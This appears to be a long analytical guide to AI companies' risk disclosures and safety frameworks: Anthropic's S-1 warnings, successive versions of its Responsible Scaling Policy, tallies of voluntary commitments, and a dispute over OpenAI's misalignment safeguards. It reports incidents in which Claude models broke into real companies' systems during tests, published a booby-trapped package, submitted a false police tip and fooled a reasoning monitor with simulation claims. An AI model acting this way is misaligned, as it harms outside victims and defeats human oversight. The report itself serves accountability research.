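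Other cases have followed, several of which the law firm Katten reviewed in June 2026. In 2025 the appeals court in New York let investors sue the exercise-bike maker Peloton, which had warned that it might end up with too much inventory. The investors alleged that Peloton already had too much and was selling it at a discount. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled similarly against the toy company Funko. The court found that a warning about what might hurt a business contains an "implicit assertion" that the problem hasn't occurred yet, so the warning is partly a statement about the present.

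The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, disagrees, and held in 2015 that risk factors are "not meant to educate investors on what harms are currently affecting the company". In a more recent case, a company had warned that losing any of its ten largest clients would hurt revenue, but didn't say that some were considering leaving. Ervine (2026) reports in *A Disclaimer for Your Risk Factors* that the court again sided with the company, reasoning that such a warning shouldn't lead a reasonable investor to "infer anything about the present". The same warning could therefore support a lawsuit in San Francisco but not in Cincinnati.

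These rulings against companies only allowed the cases to go ahead, at a stage when judges assume that the investors' allegations are true. None established that anyone committed fraud. In a 2024 case against the software company SolarWinds, a federal judge observed that it is relatively uncommon for claims based on risk warnings to get even this far.

Katten cites an example from earlier case law that is also useful outside securities filings. If a company warns that "input prices may rise", nobody would conclude that prices have been flat until now, but if it warns that the price of its main input may rise above $5, people will assume that the price is currently below $5. The more specific a warning about what could happen, the more strongly it implies that it hasn't happened yet. A warning that a model could break out of a test and into a real company's database strongly implies that none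 has, while a warning that criminals could misuse AI implies almost nothing about the past, because everyone knows that some have.

To cancel that implication, the law firm Gibson Dunn recommended in early 2026 that companies add a disclaimer to the introduction of their risk factors. The disclaimer, which Ervine reproduces, presents the warnings as beliefs about the future and any past events as only examples. Under it, the list of examples is not a "representation as to whether or not such factors have occurred in the past". Judges in the Ninth Circuit may not accept this, since a company could paste the same paragraph above any warning, however misleading. But where the disclaimer appears, a reader can't tell from "could" whether the event has happened, and can only find out by searching for incidents.

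### Sorting five of Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Companies file an S-1 before they first sell shares to the American public. Katten points out that the statutory safe harbor for forecasts doesn't apply to these first offerings, so Anthropic can't rely on it. Anthropic can still use a similar defence that judges developed, which also requires sufficiently specific warnings.

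The risk factors take up about 69,800 of the 240,000 words in Anthropic's IPO filing, or 29%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 15,600 words in Meta's equivalent filing. Despite this length, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company downplays the danger "quite a lot" and treats most problems of alignment (whether a model does what people intend) as ordinary business matters.

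Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes or paraphrases the five warnings below.

| Subject | Warning | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI | Past event |
| Internal use | Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research | Present trend |
| Misalignment | The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | Present trend |
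| Internal use | Misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work" or lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls" | Possibility |
| Misalignment | Increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" | Possibility |

Anthropic states some risks as past or present facts. The warning about concealment is an uncomfortable one to give investors in that form. But these statements leave out a good deal. The one on cyberattacks refers to AI in general, so investors can't tell from it whether the attackers used Claude.

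The document gives the direction of the two trends but not their size. "A large and growing share" of code could mean 40% or 95%, and human staff would have far less control over the work at 95%. Leaving out the size can also matter in court. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York let investors sue Hesai, which makes sensors for cars. Hesai had warned that newer products would reduce its profit margins, but it hadn't said how much lower the margins on those products were.

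### Comparing the possibilities with what had happened

By the time Anthropic filed the S-1, it had published three disclosures about its models' behaviour in tests.

The first came on 30 July, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to find hidden text on a practice network. It had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

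- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public library of code. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model used stolen credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
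- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

After OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

The second disclosure, on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. It also revised Anthropic's July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It found two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued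 the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The September account of the Opus 4.7 attack also describes more serious harm than July's, including bulk downloads of user data and deleted records. A company's first account of an incident may be incomplete, so anyone running this test should look for the latest one.

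The third disclosure came on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages in July when it found a police form about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip about seeing someone near the scene. Anthropic's instructions had prohibited several kinds of action, but not submitting forms. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had exploited software flaws on outside servers. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

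The table takes the two possibilities from the S-1 apart and compares them with these events.

| Words in the S-1 | Closest event disclosed before 26 October | Had it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| "take harmful actions independently" | Four break-ins, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours | Yes |
| "at scale" | One copy of Claude in each run, but one package ran on 15 systems | Arguably not |
| "without human intervention" | No person took part during the runs, and Anthropic found out months after the earliest ones | Yes |
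| "operating outside of our intended controls" | Models used internet access that Anthropic believed was closed | Partly, because the control was never in place |
| "could undermine that work" (coding and research) | None | Not on this evidence |

The fourth row depends on whether a safety test counts as "internal use", which is debatable. The fifth warning says misalignment "could" cause harm. The July explanation would also have given Anthropic a decent defence of that wording, because if the break-ins were operational accidents, harm from misalignment was still hypothetical. Anthropic gave up that defence in September, seven weeks before it filed.

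Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes another phrase from the filing, "Even if our own models do not cause such harm", which opens a warning about a serious incident involving any company's AI. The phrase is defensible if "such harm" means independent action at scale, though an investor could infer from it that Anthropic's models had never harmed anyone.

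Anthropic may still have told investors about the incidents, since reporters quote the most dramatic lines of a filing and the account could be elsewhere in it. A reader can check by searching the S-1 and every amendment for "unauthorized access", "evaluation", "Irregular", "PyPI" and "Philadelphia". Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it contained new text on AI safety. Eight days later, the company disclosed in another amendment that it had crossed its threshold for automated research.

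If the incidents appear beside the warnings, the word "could" is harmless. If they appear only in a distant section, a careful investor would find them but most people wouldn't. If they appear nowhere, the warnings would fail this test. A lawsuit might still not succeed, because investors would have to show that the omission mattered to them, and Anthropic had published all three accounts on its own website. Alphabet, by contrast, had kept its bug secret.

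### The same risk in the August risk report

Anthropic's August risk report covers one risk in the table, misaligned behaviour inside the company, in much more depth. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* quotes the report's definition, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation "could use its affordances to autonomously exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. The definition also uses "could", but the report goes further than the definition.

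| | S-1 passage | August risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Damage to Anthropic's code, research and control of its models | Tampering that could lead to a catastrophe |
| Likelihood | "Could" | "Low", raised from "very low" |
| Safeguards | None in the quoted text | Monitoring, code review, isolated test environments and classifiers that block actions |
| Weaknesses | The company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Four limitations, including that models may have more hidden abilities than Anthropic believes |

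Anthropic's risk report makes its case in eight claims, most with a stated degree of confidence. The company judges that its safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does, which it considers very unlikely to exist. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the overall rating, so incidents that had already occurred changed its estimate of future risk.

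The S-1 passage on its own would get "named only". The risk report supports "partly mitigated", because it identifies particular safeguards and includes tests of the monitoring. It can't support more than that. Anthropic's monitoring did not yet cover all internal use, and in September the company found that its new monitors for reviewing a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated claims to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor as well. (Separate monitors that block actions as they happen did catch it.)

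The documents differ mostly because they serve different purposes. Reassurance weakens a legal warning but is part of a risk report's argument, so readers should judge Anthropic's safeguards by the risk report. The S-1 is still worth reading for facts that matter mainly to people with a financial stake. For example, Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so Anthropic may have no way to transfer that risk.

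### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing presents all harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, and that it includes job losses and rogue agents because they might hurt the share price. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, many of which have already harmed people. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention deskilling, as when doctors lose abilities they no longer practise. He proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harms to everyone else.

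The State of AI noted before the filing came out that the risk factors in a prospectus are meant as a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy the stock. Chakravorti largely agrees, since he traces the prospectus back to the railway manias, when investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. He is asking for a second document, and he has an interest in the idea because it would draw on the register he runs.

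The reply works as a defence of the S-1, but the public still lacks the information. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it acknowledges on the first pages of the filing that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those people. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's reporting on this describes effort instead of results. The risk reports provide only some of the missing information, because they deal with catastrophes.

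A warning that mentions only harm to the company can stay hypothetical long after other people have been hurt. The police in Philadelphia treated the false tip as spam and did not investigate it, so it may never cost Anthropic's shareholders anything. But Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". A reader who searches only for lawsuits and lost revenue would not count the incident, so the search in the third step should cover harm to anyone.

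## Comparing successive versions of a safety framework

A company may weaken or remove a promise when it updates its safety framework. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It summarised the changes each time, but a company chooses what its summary includes, so a reader who relied on an old promise has to compare the full texts.

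### How to compare two versions

1. Get the full text of both versions. If the company keeps only the latest one online, the Internet Archive may have the other.
2. Go through the old version clause by clause and find where the new one deals with the same duty. Start from the old text, because a deleted promise leaves no trace in the new one.
3. Class each change as stricter, looser, clearer or moved to another document.
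4. Find the reason the company gave, and when it gave it.
5. Check which models the company was testing or releasing in the weeks around the change.

The third step is to look for something the company could do that one version allows and the other forbids. The change is stricter if only the new version forbids it, and looser if only the old one did. If there is no such case, the new wording is just clearer. An edit can be stricter in one situation and looser in another, and then both are worth recording.

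Small edits can be easy to miss. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promised that "separate internal reviewers" would provide feedback on each risk report. In version 3.4 (2026), the company "will solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which is slightly looser because it could do this without separate reviewers. The edit probably came in version 3.1, because the change log for that version mentions internal feedback, but not whether the rule became looser or stricter. The summary on Anthropic's website describes two other changes and "smaller edits for style and clarity".

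The website summary of the March 2025 updates leaves out a bigger change. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. According to the policy's change log, it did so because the promise added needless complexity. The summary describes the updates as minor and lists three other changes, including a new commitment to reconsider thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level.

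Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety framework online and publishes marked-up copies of several small updates, which makes them easier to compare. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, is the most important change, but Anthropic listed no marked-up copy for it, so readers have to match the clauses themselves.

### What edits reveal in company filings

The best evidence that edits are worth reading comes from finance. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) studied how American companies changed the wording of their quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014. An investor who bought shares in companies that changed little and bet against those that changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88 percentage points a month, after adjusting for standard risk factors. *Beware Changes in Firm Financial Reporting Practices?*, LeCompte's summary of a February 2018 draft of the paper, gives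 a range of 0.18 to 0.55 points a month.

Edits also predicted later profits and even bankruptcies, and edits to the risk-factor section were especially informative. Share prices didn't react when the reports came out, only when the news arrived later, which suggests to Cohen and colleagues that investors were not paying attention to the changes. They had a lot to read: annual reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*

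The researchers used four measures of how similar two texts are. One of them, the Jaccard similarity, is easy to calculate by hand:

similarity = different words that appear in both texts ÷ different words that appear in either

Take an invented clause, "We will pause training until the safeguards pass our tests", and two possible replacements.

| New clause | Words in both | Words in either | Similarity |
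|---|---|---|---|
| "We may pause training until the safeguards pass our tests." | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
| "Training stops if any safeguard fails testing, and resumes once it passes." | 1 | 21 | 0.05 |

The first replacement scores as nearly unchanged even though it turns a duty into a permission, while the second scores as new text even though it mostly keeps the duty. The measure can still help identify companies that have rewritten much of a long annual report, but judging a change to a single clause requires reading it.

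There is another reason not to rely too heavily on this study. Companies tend to reuse last year's report, so a change usually means somebody had a reason to make it. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its policy five times in less than five months, and an edit alone is less informative when edits are that common. There are also too few AI safety frameworks to repeat the study on them with any confidence.

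### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's original policy was an if-then commitment to stop if a model reached a certain level of danger without matching safeguards in place. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

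Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It put the strong requirements among the recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The new version is plainly looser on pausing, because it lets Anthropic train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards if its competitors are less careful. The earlier version did not allow this unless Anthropic invoked an exception or revised the policy.

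Version 3.0 is stricter on disclosure. It introduced the regular risk reports and the public roadmap of safety goals, and it requires outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic (2026) opened its announcement with the aims of reinforcing what had worked and increasing transparency and accountability, so a reader who stopped there would not have learned about the loss that came with these gains.

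Anthropic explains the reason more frankly in the policy itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it gave up the commitment because it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

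Holden Karnofsky advocated for the new version. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the 2025 version already had an exception for cases where competitors were reckless. But a commitment with an exception still puts the burden on the company to show that the exception applies. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and points out that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them.

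GovAI takes a position between the two. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow, but it worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The fifth step of the procedure reveals that version 3.0 replaced one of Anthropic's old thresholds for automating AI research with a more demanding one. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had mitigated the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. The timing looks bad, though it doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic had also just published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, without waiting for the threshold to require one.

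### Thresholds that move

A company can keep a safeguard but weaken its commitment by changing what triggers the safeguard. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since February.

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April | As before, but the doubling applies to AI's overall progress, not to researchers' productivity |
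| 3.4, July | Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it |

The April edit is mostly a clarification, but it established the more demanding reading. That reading is more demanding because doubling each researcher's output does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

July's edit excludes a case that some readers might have counted. Suppose new ideas became so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI tools restored it. AI would have doubled the pace relative to progress without it, but the field would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic says this shouldn't count because the threshold is meant to catch the start of an accelerating loop. That reason is sensible, but the edit took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which the August risk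 report assessed the company's models against the threshold, and METR later found it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

The words "or expect" have the opposite effect, because they can make the threshold apply sooner. When Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, it relied on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said the company did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Under February's wording, which depended on what a model could do, Anthropic could perhaps have waited.

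Its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon also became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In February it applied to AI that could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19. Since May the AI must be able to replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle, but harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough. Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the other ways a model could help. A comparison that noted only the narrower definition of help would miss that the threshold now covers less severe harm.

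Some of the other edits since February are simpler to class:

| Edit | Class | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of a risk report (3.2) | Stricter | Management no longer has the only say |
| Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff (3.4) | Looser | Fewer people can object to a redaction |
| Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions (3.4) | Stricter on paper | It was already doing so |
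| A report covers the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication (3.4) | Looser | A very recent model can fall outside it |

Anthropic argues that the last of these makes the reports more thorough, because staff no longer have to add late developments at short notice.

A clause's scope can also change when it moves between documents. The policy's plan to outdo the bug bounties at finding jailbreaks applies to "deployment safeguards" in general, but the matching goal in Anthropic's roadmap, which the company completed in October, covers only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. "Completed" therefore doesn't apply to every safeguard. Readers can check this in the roadmap archive, which preserves the goal's original wording and date beside the result.

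### Clauses that depend on competitors

Version 3.0 also reversed the role competitors play in Anthropic's policy. Previously, a reckless competitor could be a reason to relax a safeguard. Now Anthropic's two commitments to delay a highly capable model apply only when competitors are well behind or demonstrably careful. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at similar cost, a third clause commits Anthropic to make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything.

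OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer, warning that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

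Both clauses make a company's safeguards less certain, but OpenAI's requires a public acknowledgement, so outsiders would at least know that the company had used it. These are the 2025 wordings, so anyone relying on either clause should check the company's current framework. Searching for "other developers", "competitors", "marginal" and "industry" can help, because clauses like these often sit in an introduction or an appendix, away from the safeguards they qualify.

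### Which document is binding

A clause can also lose force if it is in the wrong document. In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document for complying with SB 53. Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic was the first major technology company to release such a plan. Anthropic supported the law and argued that it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments.

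Two months afterwards, Anthropic openly gave up its commitment to pause, which was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a document it calls voluntary. The legal duties to follow a published framework and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change apply only to the framework a company publishes under the law. Anthropic gave reasons for version 3.0 of its policy anyway, but a company that keeps its most detailed promises in a voluntary document could change them without explanation.

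Readers can tell which document is legally binding by checking whether it cites the statute and uses its definitions. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves the statutory definition to "separate compliance frameworks". The comparison then has to cover both documents, because moving a safeguard from the compliance framework to the voluntary policy would loosen the commitment even if the wording stayed the same.

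### Telling learning from retreat

A looser rule isn't always worse. Mowshowitz, who is critical of Anthropic's changes, accepts that companies would never write strict rules if they could never relax them. But he wants a much higher bar for relaxing rules, especially when a model is about to trigger them, and wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count.

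A change to a safety framework counts as learning only if the company records it in a dated change log and states the reason. A harder test is whether a company that loosened a rule would have tightened it if the evidence had pointed the other way. For example, a company that relaxes a testing rule because the tests keep finding nothing should be willing to tighten it when they find something.

Anthropic's first big revision, in October 2024, does fairly well. The company reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. A sceptic could reply that it might have hired more testers instead. But the same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and Anthropic began tracking those gaps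 systematically. The evidence led the company to test less often but also to monitor the quality of its tests more closely, as one would hope from a company that was learning.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, is harder to defend. It narrowed the security standard for Anthropic's more dangerous models, which no longer had to be protected against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. It argued that attackers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. The argument may well be right, but the change log cites no new finding to support it, and Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the stricter rule.

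By this test, version 3.0 weakened the rule on pausing, though Anthropic explained the change honestly. Under the competitor clauses, the same reasoning would tighten the rule again if every competitor became careful and Anthropic could tell.

A company may also adopt a safety practice before its policy requires it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent voluntary steps, including the pause on releasing new advanced models, as ones "we hope to formalize over time". Readers can check whether the next version of the policy does this. A new clause with a firm verb and a condition for ending the pause would turn a decision the company can reverse at any time into a commitment.

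## Checking whether past safety promises were kept

A company can leave a promise unchanged in its safety framework for years without doing what it promised. Comparing versions of the framework won't reveal this, so a reader also has to check what the company did. Outsiders can often find out whether a company applied a safeguard it promised last year, and the answer helps them judge promises they can't check yet.

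A company's record of keeping promises is most useful for predicting whether it will keep promises of the same kind. A company that has published ten reports on time will probably publish the eleventh on time. That record is much weaker evidence that it would hold back a finished product, because doing so would cost it far more.

### Turning a promise into an event

1. Copy the promise word for word from the version in force when the company had to act.
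2. Rewrite it as an event that an outsider could observe, with a date.
3. Before searching, write down what would count as keeping the promise and what would count as breaking it.
4. Search the company's own pages first, then the news and the trackers that watchdog groups run. Look for the company's reply to any complaint.
5. Record the promise as kept, broken, disputed or impossible to check.

"Disputed" is for cases where the company has a real argument that it complied, perhaps because the wording allows two readings. A flat denial isn't enough. "Impossible to check" means the public evidence would look the same whether or not the company kept its promise. A promise whose trigger hasn't occurred gets no mark, since a pledge to stop at some level of danger doesn't require the company to do anything until a model reaches that level.

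In a draft safety framework published on 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." This is easy to check because it specifies an event, a new version on xAI's website, and a deadline, 10 May. The next version is dated 20 August, 102 days late. "Plan to" is not a firm commitment, so strictly speaking xAI missed a target rather than broke a promise. But xAI had also promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to adopt a framework, and Gallagher counts the August version as six months late by that promise's deadline because the February draft was mostly placeholders.

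If a company has made enough promises, a reader can tally them. Suppose twelve have fallen due, of which six were kept, two were broken, one is disputed and three cannot be checked. The company kept 75% of the eight settled promises. A fairer summary is a range of 50% to 83%, which comes from counting the other four as all broken or all kept. Luck could also explain the result for the settled promises, because a company that keeps only half its promises on average would keep at least six out of eight about one time in seven.

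### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have internal and outside testers attack their models, to share information about dangers, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

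Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each question about each of the 16 companies, two researchers independently judged whether documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The whole team settled disagreements.

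The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the top three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each got two points out of three. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider-risk programme.

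Companies also scored poorly, at 34.4%, on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. I find those zeros more damning than the ones for weight security. A company has good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, but a bounty only works if people know about it, so a company that had one would almost certainly have announced it.

### What a score from public evidence can miss

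A zero in this study means the researchers didn't find sufficient proof, so it combines two of the four records, "broken" and "impossible to check". Apple demonstrably satisfied four of the 30 points, and the other 26 could be anything from broken promises to good practices that Apple never described. The companies had promised to publish evidence in only one commitment, the one on public reporting. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

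Some scores are too generous. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-made images and sound so that people can recognise them, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that produce images or sound. The eight companies that did averaged 83.9%. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though they note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even if the company was also doing something that undermined those steps.

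The method also leaves out journalism, leaks and outside analysis. The researchers chose this to be fair, since it lets each company control its own score. But a company could publish a good description of a practice it had abandoned and still get the point.

The wording of the promises also made them hard to score. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their first judgements. This is moderate agreement, because about half of all points went to "yes", so two people marking at random would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments. In one, companies commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to name an event that would show a company had failed to do that.

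The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. All sixteen companies met the criterion for reporting what their models can do, but most companies would report this anyway to sell their models. The study recommends that future commitments include a report, perhaps six months later, on what each company did differently as a result. The scores are now two years old, so they are more useful as an example of how to check promises than as a current ranking.

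### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and covers more than promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on the US school scale. They used evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, collected up to 3 June, including survey responses from five of the companies. Each expert chose how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

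| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

These grades can't replace a record of promises, because a company that breaks ambitious commitments can get the same C as one that keeps modest ones. However, the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger limit, and that some now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. The reviewers argue that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

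It's better to keep withdrawn promises on the list, with the date of withdrawal, as with Anthropic's commitment to pause. A company that withdraws a promise before the triggering condition occurs hasn't strictly broken it. But if the list left out such promises, a company could cancel every difficult one just before it took effect and still have a perfect record.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute that grades the companies has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the panel's members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a campaign group whose lawyer is among OpenAI's critics in the dispute described below. Two of the indicators are whether a company took part in the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.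 Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their weights and let customers add their own controls.

I would give the letter grades less weight than the finding about pausing. The grades depend on what the panel thinks a company ought to do, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new frameworks, whatever they think of the institute.

### OpenAI and the safeguards against misalignment

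The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Three of its cases from 2025 and 2026 show how differently such disputes can turn out when a reader checks the documents.

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model that reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The safeguards are meant to stop the model from doing harm on its own initiative, for instance by disabling the systems that monitor it, while the company's staff use it.

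On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) refers to "activating the associated safeguards". Much later, OpenAI explains that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree about what was missing but disagree about whether the framework required it.

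OpenAI says the wording was "ambiguous" and that it meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It says it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 and other safety laws (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

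The framework gives OpenAI some support, because the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the same row of the table, in the column that describes the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, included the misalignment safeguards in its list of what a High cyber rating would trigger, but qualified them with "probably". It was published in April 2025, ten months before anyone had a reason to argue about this point.

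But the column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. The framework also lists arguments for why a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The natural reading is that OpenAI should have made this argument in a safeguards report and had its Safety Advisory Group assess it. OpenAI's reading is that a model that lacks autonomy doesn't need a report. The spokesperson did say that the group had confirmed the lack of autonomy, so OpenAI may have done some of this work in a different form.

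OpenAI also applied opposite burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy in the same card. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it acknowledged that it lacked robust tests and relied on substitutes, then treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. Elsewhere in the card, it described the model's results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".

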